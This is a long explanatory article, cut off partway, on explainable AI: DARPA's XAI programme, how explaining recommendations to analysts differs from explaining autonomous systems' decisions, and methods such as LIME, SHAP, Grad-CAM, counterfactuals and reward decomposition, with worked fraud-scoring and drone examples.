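# Explaining AI recommendations to analysts and the decisions of autonomous systems: goals, methods and evaluation

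## How does explaining a recommendation differ from explaining an autonomous system's decision?

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a certain output or behaved in a certain way. The need arises mainly with machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, so even its engineers often cannot tell why it gave one answer and not another. The field deals with two situations that are easy to confuse. In the recommendation case, an AI system recommends something and a person decides what to do about it. In the autonomy case, the system acts by itself and a person has to judge when to rely on it.

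Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrated each case with one person. David Gunning was then setting up a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, and was addressing prospective bidders.

One of Gunning's two examples is an intelligence analyst searching a huge store of video and other data. Software flags a clip for her with the label "two trucks performing a loading activity", and she must decide whether to report it, look into it further or let it go. The explanation comes with the label and is meant to help her decide by showing why the software chose this clip and not another. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning recalled a government analyst whose algorithms suggested what to investigate, but who had to put her own name on whatever she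 sent forward and would take the blame if the suggestion was wrong.

When a drone comes back early from a mission, its operator can no longer change how the flight went. But as Gunning remarked in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, the operator will still want a debriefing that explains why the vehicle succeeded, failed or turned around. Once the operator understands what the drone did, he can decide which tasks to give it next time.

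### Classifiers and policies

The software that flagged the analyst's clip is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Engineers train it on examples that people have already labelled (supervised learning), and it then handles each new clip separately. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write this as y = f(x), with one input x, one output y, and an explanation that connects them.

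A drone has to pick an action at every moment, and the rule it uses to pick is called its policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but much of the research on explaining autonomous systems concerns policies learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that the training environment returns after each action. For a surveillance drone, engineers might set it at plus 10 for photographing a target, minus 1 for every minute in the air and minus 100 for a crash.

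*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the standard formal description, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a) that scores action a in state s, and a transition function p that gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy π assigns each state either an action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each available action. The return is the reward accumulated from some point onwards. The function Q(s, a) estimates the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

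Suppose the drone reaches a ridge with 40 per cent of its battery left, and that Q is 4 for flying on and 7 for turning back, so it turns back. Each value summarises the predicted results of that choice, including the photographs the drone would miss and the chance that it runs out of power over the next valley. A full answer to "why did it turn back?" therefore has to mention these consequences as well as what the sensors registered at the ridge. Not every reinforcement learning method computes such values explicitly, but all of them tune the policy to the return, so explaining their decisions also involves consequences. Explaining the label on the truck clip does not, because the label has no effect on which clip comes next.

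Both programs now usually contain deep neural networks, which store what they have learned as a very large number of numerical weights. People can see the inputs and outputs, but they cannot work out from the weights how one led to the other, so these networks are often called black boxes. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that early AI systems worked by logical inference over symbols and could print a trace of their steps. Those traces often failed to give users the understanding they needed, and the systems broke down too easily in real conditions. Machine learning performed far better but produced no such trace.

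Gunning gave AFCEA the example of a network that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. When researchers traced which parts of the pictures influenced the result, they found that it was the snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. Because the classifier was right most of the time, someone who saw only its labels would have had no reason to expect it to mislabel a husky photographed in snow.

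In this field, an explanation is whatever a system or an attached tool presents to a person to account for an output or a stretch of behaviour. It may be a highlighted patch of an image, a sentence, a similar past case or an annotated replay. Researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern a single decision, from global ones, which describe the system's general logic. The person's mental model, an internal picture of how the system works and what it will do, connects the two. Gunning told TechTalks that some systems would offer only local explanations, but in a way that let users build a mental model and so get a global idea of how the system would perform.

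The analyst can get much use from one sound local explanation, but the operator needs a mental model of the system because he is choosing among missions that have not happened yet. He also has more than one thing to ask about. Saulières, who reviewed over 250 papers on reinforcement learning, sorts explanations by whether they address a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of actions and events, or the whole policy.

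### The DARPA programme

DARPA's explainable AI programme made the distinction explicit and organised research around it. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The agency wanted machine learning techniques that would produce more explainable models while keeping a high level of performance, and interfaces that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

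Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. Only the rationale concerns an individual output, while the other two requirements concern the system as a whole. An explanation could therefore satisfy the analyst with her clip without meeting either of those requirements.

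The call set two "challenge problem areas", data analytics and autonomy, and gave a separate reason for each. In data analytics, analysts were already working with algorithms that raised many false alarms and whose models could become outdated. They spent time checking whether each suggestion supported or contradicted the hypotheses they were weighing. In autonomy, DARPA anticipated a future need. It expected test pilots and operators to try out new autonomous systems and determine how and when to use them, often in conditions that differed from the design specifications and on missions that nobody had anticipated. The agency wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that matter to these users, not of low-level motor control. In 2019 Gunning still said that autonomous systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet", so the autonomy teams worked in simulation.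 One team had to explain the decisions of a system trained to find lost hikers in a national park.

DARPA also paired intelligence analysis with classification, and autonomous systems with reinforcement learning. It chose these pairings as test problems, and the learning method is a poor way to define the two cases, which differ in who carries out the decision. A drone's policy usually depends on a vision component that classifies what the camera picks up, as Gunning himself pointed out, and a recommendation can come from almost any sort of program.

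Behind the programme stood an assumption about accuracy. The best-performing methods, deep learning above all, seemed the hardest to explain, while methods that people could follow, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The call proposed three strategies for easing this tension:

- Deep explanation modifies deep learning itself, so that a network learns features a person can recognise, or adds a second network that generates explanations of the original one.
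- The interpretable-models strategy uses a more structured kind of model from the start, for instance a list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- Model induction leaves the system as it is, treats it as a black box and infers a simpler, approximate model from experiments with its inputs and outputs.

Model induction works with almost any system, but the approximate model it produces may be easy to follow and still misdescribe the original. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes the system. Explanations produced by other methods may also be unfaithful, including those from a second network that has learned to produce plausible sentences.

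Gunning (2017) lists the eleven developer teams in a progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Three teams, led by UC Berkeley, UCLA and the company Charles River Analytics, worked on both data analytics and autonomy. Oregon State University, Carnegie Mellon University and the research company PARC worked only on autonomy. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers worked only on data analytics. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, supplied expertise on the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator and planned to compare users with and without explanations.

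In the data analytics category, Texas A&M looked for misinformation in news and social media, and UT Dallas worked on recognising activities in cooking videos. In the autonomy category, PARC worked with a simulated unmanned aircraft and Oregon State with a real-time strategy game. Charles River Analytics worked in both categories, building causal models of what drove a network's output. Gunning and Aha report that it demonstrated this approach on pedestrian detection for analytics and on the Atari game Amidar for autonomy. So the agency did not think the two categories needed separate sciences. The same technique might serve both, provided that the interface was designed around the questions its particular users had.

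Gunning decided early to serve lay users and to leave developers to the visualisation tools that others were already building. Developers want to find and repair faults, and they can work with material that would overwhelm an analyst. Testers want to know under which conditions a system fails, though they overlap with operators, since the operator in DARPA's call was a test operator. People affected by a decision, such as a customer whose payment a bank has blocked, want a reason they can contest or something they can change.

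### What the person has to decide

Explaining a recommendation has different goals from explaining an autonomous system's decision, and most of the differences come from when the person becomes involved.

| | Recommendation case | Autonomy case |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the explanation | One output: a label, an answer or an item | A course of behaviour, or the policy behind it |
| Timing | Before the person decides | Mostly in a later review, sometimes during the action |
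| The person's decision | Accept, reject or pursue the item | Delegate, intervene or restrict |
| Right answer to check against | Usually exists, but may arrive late | Rarely for a single action; the whole run counts |
| Cost of a mistake | Time lost on false alarms, missed items, blame for the analyst | Harm before anyone reviews it, and wrong delegation afterwards |

Researchers have long studied advice-giving software. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, found 1,209 papers and selected 217, covering expert systems, recommender systems and related systems. Their selection criteria come close to describing the recommendation case. The explanation had to address an end user, usually the person responsible for the final decision. It had to concern a specific decision rather than general background knowledge, and the system had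 to be choosing from a limited number of alternatives.

Nunes and Jannach also point out that explanations can help users make better decisions or can persuade them to make a particular choice. Persuasion may be enough for an online shop, but it is risky for the analyst, because an explanation that makes every flagged clip look convincing will lead her to accept false alarms along with real finds. Her goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

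In robotics, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes "data-driven" explainable AI, which accounts for how the input data led a model to its decision, from a "goal-driven" kind for agents and robots that pursue goals over time. In its example, which resembles Gunning's drone, a robot plans and carries out an exploration, then answers a supervisor's questions. The robot has to report which alternatives came up during planning, which actions it took and why, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. A highlighted patch of an image could convey very little of this. Sado and colleagues want the user to understand the robot's capabilities and limitations, which again means giving the operator a mental model of the system.

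A recommendation doesn't always have a clear right answer. A label saying that a clip shows trucks loading is either right or wrong, and an experimenter who knows which can count how often people accept correct and incorrect labels. Working analysts may not find out whether a label was right until much later, if at all. Even when the label is correct, people still have to judge whether the clip matters to an investigation.

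The difficulty is greater with the drone. Turning back at the ridge may have been sensible even if the weather cleared ten minutes later, and two different routes can both complete a mission. In Chaduvula and colleagues' formal account, an agent produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T) of states, actions and observations, and success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. Explaining one step then means explaining why the agent took that action at that point, given its alternatives and everything that had happened so far.

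They also tested whether the difference matters in practice. Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input for its influence on the output, produced stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. On two benchmarks for software agents, it showed which broad aspects of behaviour correlated with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify which constraint an agent had violated in a particular failed run. A language model that checked each run's log against a list of criteria did locate such violations. For example, inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. Part of the contrast comes from the set-up, because scores for broad aspects of behaviour cannot identify a particular step. Still, the result fits the general argument that a ranking of influences does not tell an operator where a mission went wrong.

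The consequences of error also differ. A bad recommendation does no harm until someone acts on it, so the analyst can still reject it. An autonomous system has usually acted by the time anyone reviews its decision, so an explanation can only prevent later mistakes about what to delegate to it. An operator will delegate too much if he mistakes one lucky flight for competence, and will leave a useful machine on the ground if he mistakes a justified retreat for a malfunction.

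### Drivers and users who approve each step

Some people are in both positions at once. The driver of a partly automated car is an operator, because the car steers and brakes, but she may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. A review after the drive comes too late to help with that decision, and she has no time to read a reason. An explanation can give her an accurate mental model beforehand of the situations the car handles badly. Otherwise, it must be short enough to take in at a glance.

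Attention is a further problem that explanation alone does not solve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to describe what they call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch a process instead of taking part in it lose track of the situation, yet they must be ready to intervene at the critical moment. Bainbridge described the underlying irony in 1983, that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

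Mitchell and colleagues discuss software agents, which blur the line between recommendations and autonomous decisions in a different way. These agents are programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents ask for permission before taking certain actions, such as deleting a folder. The user is then in the analyst's position and can accept or refuse the proposal. But whether the deletion is safe depends on what the agent has already done and what it will do next, so a reason for that single action is of little use without an account of the whole run. The user may also be unable to undo an action approved by mistake.

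The user of an agent is supposed to oversee it while finishing a task of her own. Mitchell and colleagues observe that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a condition known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts, most of them probably for safe, routine commands, and on several plans the agent no longer asks for approval by default. When an agent stops asking, its user moves from the analyst's position to the operator's: she must review finished work and decide how much to delegate next time.

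That change affects what she needs to know and when. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) observes that agents require less back-and-forth with their users than chatbots do. It proposes that agents offer three kinds of explanation, covering actions and process, uncertainty, and coordination, and that users choose which kind they see and when. The information needed for an explanation is usually already in the agent's log of its steps. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) found that tools for analysing such logs mostly serve developers who are debugging, and they built one for end users that turns a log into a step-by-step report and a short narrative. The tool also flags places where the agent acted as if something were settled although nothing in the log supported it, but it doesn't judge whether the agent's final answer is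 correct.

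## How are recommendations to an analyst explained?

Suppose a bank's model gives a card payment a fraud score of 0.70, and an analyst has to decide whether to block the payment, release it or call the customer. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that a bare yes or no is inadequate, because the analyst needs to know which factors influenced the result and how confident the prediction is. Most methods for finding these factors are applied after the model has produced its score, without changing the model. Researchers call the results post hoc explanations.

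### LIME: a simple model around one payment

A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one payment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and named it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is an example of what DARPA called model induction, and "model-agnostic" means that it works with any classifier. For the flagged payment it goes like this:

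1. Describe the payment by features that the analyst understands, such as the amount, the country and the type of merchant, and mark each one 1 for "present".
2. Make a few thousand altered copies by switching random selections of features to 0, which in practice means putting some neutral value in their place.
3. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real payment.
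5. Fit a linear model to the scores, using at most K features and letting the heaviest copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its string of ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any g with more than K features. The analyst sees a short bar chart. The amount and the country might push the score up, while a merchant that the customer has used for years pulls it down.

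Such a chart can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared almost exclusively in the atheism posts of the training set.

The bars describe only the linear stand-in, which cannot fit the bank's model well if that model bends sharply even among very similar payments. An analyst cannot judge the fit from the bars alone, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting it. LIME also draws its copies at random, so a second run can produce different bars for the same payment. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this uncertainty, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results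 for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as those of SHAP, its main rival.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

LIME's weights need not add up to any particular total, which makes it hard to check whether the list is complete (*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, 2026). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses game theory to produce scores that do add up. Its method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), is based on Shapley values (1953), which divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's score for this payment and its average score.

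Suppose a model has two features, the amount and the country. Its expected score is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.40 with the amount alone, 0.20 with the country alone and 0.70 with both. The amount adds 0.30 when it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.50 when it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.70), so its share is the average, 0.40. The country adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

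With more features the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each of the two fractions is one half.

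Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up feature scores in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, since twenty features already have over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

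The analyst sees bars that rise from the base value of 0.10 to the score of 0.70. These bars can mislead her about what would happen if one fact changed. She might see 0.20 beside the country and suppose that the score would be 0.50 without it. It would actually be 0.40, because the two features reinforce each other and SHAP has split their joint effect evenly between them.

Most models cannot run with a missing value, so when a feature is treated as "not known", the software has to fill it in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the two main options. The first keeps the known features and draws the others from a reference set of payments, which may create combinations that never occur, such as a village bakery charging £9,000. The second averages only over payments that share the known features. If payments from one country tend to be large, knowing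 the country then changes the expected score, so the country gets credit even if the model never uses it. The two options agree only when the features are independent of each other. Neither shows what causes fraud, and Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with causation a major source of misinterpretation.

### Saliency maps

Some of the analyst's evidence may be images. For example, an image classifier might label the identity card photograph that a customer used to open an account as "altered". A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, with the scores shown as colours. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the label's score. Maps made this way are detailed but noisy.

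Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, works at a coarser level. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last such layer produces a set of small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where in the image a certain learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters to the label by averaging the gradient of the label's score y over all Z positions in the grid:

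αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each grid by its αₖ, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero, leaving only evidence for the label. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches over the photograph. The analyst might see a red patch over the portrait on the card.

She would then know where the evidence was, but not what it was. The classifier may have reacted to a pasted edge, or to a shadow that also fell on honest customers' cards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog. The heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Grad-CAM is better than many methods at separating labels, and in a photograph of a cat and a dog it highlights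 a different animal for each label. But someone who sees only the map for the winning label cannot tell whether the map for the opposite label would look different.

Maps can also look convincing while having little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing networks' learned weights with random ones and redrawing the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to produce sharper maps, hardly changed, and guided backpropagation alone produced something close to the output of an edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check. In medicine, *Explanation Stability Is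 a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists.

### Past cases as explanations

An analyst who has handled thousands of payments may learn more from four old cases than from a bar chart. The simplest approach is to retrieve the past payments most similar to the new one. Bayesian teaching instead treats explanation as teaching and chooses the examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, write this as

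P(examples | y, x) ∝ f_L(y | x, examples)

where x is the new case, y is the AI's label for it, and f_L is a model of the learner. To apply this to the payment, the software would draw many random sets of past payments, say two confirmed frauds and two legitimate payments in each. For every set it would compute how probable it is that a learner who had seen only those four would label the new payment as the AI did, and it would then show the analyst one of the most effective sets. The learner is a second program that stands in for her. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), which applied the method to the diagnosis of collapsed lungs, the learner had the same architecture as the AI but was trained on just the four examples. If the stand-in is a poor model of the person, the examples will be unreliable and confusing, as *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable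 Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out.

Yang and colleagues tested their version on an image classifier. Participants saw a picture and had to predict which of two labels the AI would give it. Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the AI would choose the label they would, so they predicted "barn" for a picture of a barn that the AI had labelled "flagpole". The 76 people in this group predicted the AI's label correctly 49.8% of the time. Another 66 people, who also saw four chosen examples and saliency maps, were correct 55.0% of the time. They anticipated more of the AI's mistakes (44.0% against 32.5%) but fewer of its correct answers (78.9% against 85.3%).

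The experiment contained twice as many AI errors as correct answers, and the overall gain depends on that mix. If people predicted errors and correct answers at the same rates for an AI that is right more than about 64% of the time, those with explanations would predict it less accurately than those without. Explanations of this kind seem most useful where mistakes are common or have serious consequences.

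Bayesian teaching selects examples that lead to the AI's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is correct. If the model has wrongly flagged a payment, the analyst will see the four past cases that make the error look most reasonable. These cases fairly represent the model's behaviour, but the analyst, who has to make the decision herself, should not count them as evidence of fraud.

### What would have changed the score

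A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. For the flagged payment, the explanation might be that if the amount had been £400 instead of £1,900, the score would have been 0.45, below the bank's threshold of 0.50.

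Many changes would bring the score down, so the software searches for the smallest. Wachter and colleagues express the search as an optimisation over altered inputs x′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual payment, f is the model and y′ is the score to reach. The first term penalises altered payments that miss the target score, and the second penalises distance from the real payment. The software solves for the altered payment x′, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points gives several counterfactuals.

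What counts as "smallest" depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between its values and their median. A change of £100 therefore counts as small if amounts vary widely. This distance also favours solutions that change only one or two features, so the explanation can appear on the analyst's screen as a short sentence.

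An unconstrained search can return impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tried a cruder distance measure on a model that predicts law students' grades. The search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one solution included an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. The better distance measure produced realistic grades, but they still had to restrict race by hand.

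Even a sensible counterfactual mentions only some of the features the score depends on. If it mentions the amount but not the country, the analyst cannot conclude that the country was irrelevant. The method also treats features as independent, ignoring which ones change together in real life. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals for the people affected by decisions, not analysts. An analyst can still use one to see how close a payment came to passing, but a bank may hesitate to send the same explanation to a customer who could be a fraudster looking for the threshold.

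### Confidence scores and retrieved evidence

A confidence score is a simpler aid that tells the analyst how likely the label is to be right, without explaining the model's reasoning. It helps her decide which payments to examine first. The score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, which means that about 70 of every 100 payments scored 0.70 turn out to be fraudulent. An uncalibrated score can still rank payments. Even a calibrated score can mislead, because calibration is averaged over many payments and the score may be far off for an unusual kind.

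The system can also retrieve evidence, such as the card's last ten payments or an earlier complaint about the merchant. The analyst can check these records herself, which she cannot do with a Shapley value, and they help her judge the payment. But the model may not have used them to produce the score, so she can learn little about the model from them. The same is true of a paragraph of reasons that a language model writes from the records.

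### Why two attribution methods disagree

A bank that runs two explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, on the same payment may get two different lists of reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had often run into this. One had seen bankruptcy listed as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

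Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed more on data about loan applicants, with twenty features, than on data about criminal defendants, with seven. Disagreement was severe on news text, where the methods mostly gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank and sign. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored large patches, agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001). When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86% of their responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or that they did not know.

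The two-feature model shows how two explanations can conflict without any error. Here "switched off" is treated as "not known", and LIME fits a straight line to the four scores. The real payment has a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature off have 0.5 each, and the copy with both off has 0.25. The best-fitting line credits the amount with 0.43 and the country with 0.23. If the neighbourhood shrinks until distant copies hardly count, these figures approach 0.50 and 0.30, which add up to more than the whole score of 0.70. Kernel SHAP fits the same four scores, but its weights force the line through the scores for both features off (0.10) and both on (0.70), so it credits the amount with 0.40 and the country with 0.20.

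Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that this holds more widely. Eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a simple model to the complicated one near a given input. They differ in what they count as near (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure error. The difference in neighbourhood explains why, in Krishna and colleagues' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad but not with Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, whereas Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline to the input. Han and colleagues also showed that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

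So the analyst needs to know what each list measures, since asking which of two conflicting lists is correct often makes little sense. Sarpong and Commey propose reporting each attribution with the choices behind it, such as the reference point and the treatment of missing features. Disagreement may itself be useful. *XALIGN* (2026) displays TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side and treats conflicts as a sign that the analyst should investigate before acting. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears, because TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP estimate the same Shapley values.

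Sampling noise can add to the conflict between explanations, and it is hard to separate from the other causes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* replaced exact ages with age bands and measured how the explanations changed. Changes in SHAP's score for age correlated fairly well with changes in the model's prediction (0.42 to 0.76), while changes in LIME's score hardly did (about 0.10). LIME may have been measuring a slope, which can stay the same when the prediction changes, or sampling noise may have hidden a real effect. The experiment could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

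### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin goes further and argues that nobody should be explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions at all. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use it in place of the model. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the analyst can't tell where. Rudin would have the bank use an interpretable model instead, such as a short list of rules. The two-feature model is already interpretable. Anyone who reads its four scores can see that a large amount and a suspicious country together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. No pair of attributions can show this.

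The usual objection to models that people can read is that they are less accurate, as DARPA assumed. Its call for proposals showed this trade-off in a chart that Gunning and Aha describe as "notional", and Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data. Her own examples suggest that little or no accuracy is lost when the data are tables of meaningful features. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product used in US courts that requires more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

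Some theory supports her. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common local explanation methods tell a person nothing about a model unless one may assume that the model is fairly simple or stable. It also conjectures that only functions that are already simple have useful local explanations for every input. An engineer who can justify assuming that the bank's model is fairly simple or stable could still learn something from LIME or SHAP.

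Using readable models doesn't remove the disagreement between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that the attributions of such models differed even when the explanation method was held fixed. Two short rule lists could similarly flag the same payments for different reasons. The analyst would know exactly which rule her bank's model had applied, but not whether the data also supported a different one. Rule lists also become hard to read as they grow long, and they are of little use for pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images and proposes building some interpretability into the networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does this with a classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps changed substantially when its weights were randomised, as they should. The case for replacing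 the black box is therefore strong for the bank's payment score, which comes from a table of named features, and weaker for the identity card check.

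## How are the decisions of an autonomous system explained?

The bank's model scores a payment from the facts of that payment, but a drone may turn back at a ridge because of something in the valley beyond, which its camera has not yet captured.

Many agents hold their predictions about what lies ahead as numbers, the action values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward to expect after action a in situation s. In Q-learning, a common training method, the values start out arbitrary and the software corrects them after every action. If the action brought a reward r and led to situation s′, the software moves Q(s, a) a little way towards

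r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Over many training flights, the penalty for crashing in the valley spreads back one step at a time until it lowers the value of crossing the ridge. Q combines this penalty with everything else that affects the value, so a low Q doesn't show whether the cause was the crash, the fuel or something else.

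Each of the main methods for explaining such a decision suits a different question.

| The operator's question | Method | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action and not that one? | Reward decomposition | Predicted gains and losses of each action, by type of reward |
| What was it reacting to? | Saliency map | A heat map over the current camera image or game screen |
| How does it behave when much is at stake, and where does it fail? | Policy summary | A few short clips |
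| What happens next, and what would have happened otherwise? | Simulated outcomes | The predicted course of events under each option |
| What goal did the action serve? | Causal model | A chain of effects from the action to the goal |
| Why didn't it do what I expected? | Model reconciliation | A fact about the task that the operator had wrong |

### Splitting the value by type of reward

Engineers often build a reward by adding up several parts. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate during training, so that the system learns one Q-value for each type of reward c, and the overall value is their sum:

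Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the drone has a choice of two routes, with these values:

| | Progress | Fuel | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | +8 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| Route B | +5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| B minus A | −3 | +1 | +4 | +2 |

The drone takes route B. The totals show only that B is better by 2 points, while the bottom row shows why: B gains 4 points on collision risk and 1 on fuel but loses 3 on progress. An operator who knows that the airspace along route A is empty today can see that the decision depended on a risk that does not apply.

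Some systems have more than ten types of reward, and a chart with a bar for each would be hard to read. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore propose a minimal sufficient explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The software finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Route B's disadvantages total 3, and collision risk alone contributes 4, so the explanation omits fuel. The software then adds just enough disadvantages to show why those advantages were needed. In this case, it adds only progress. The operator reads that the drone chose B because the lower collision risk outweighed the slower progress.

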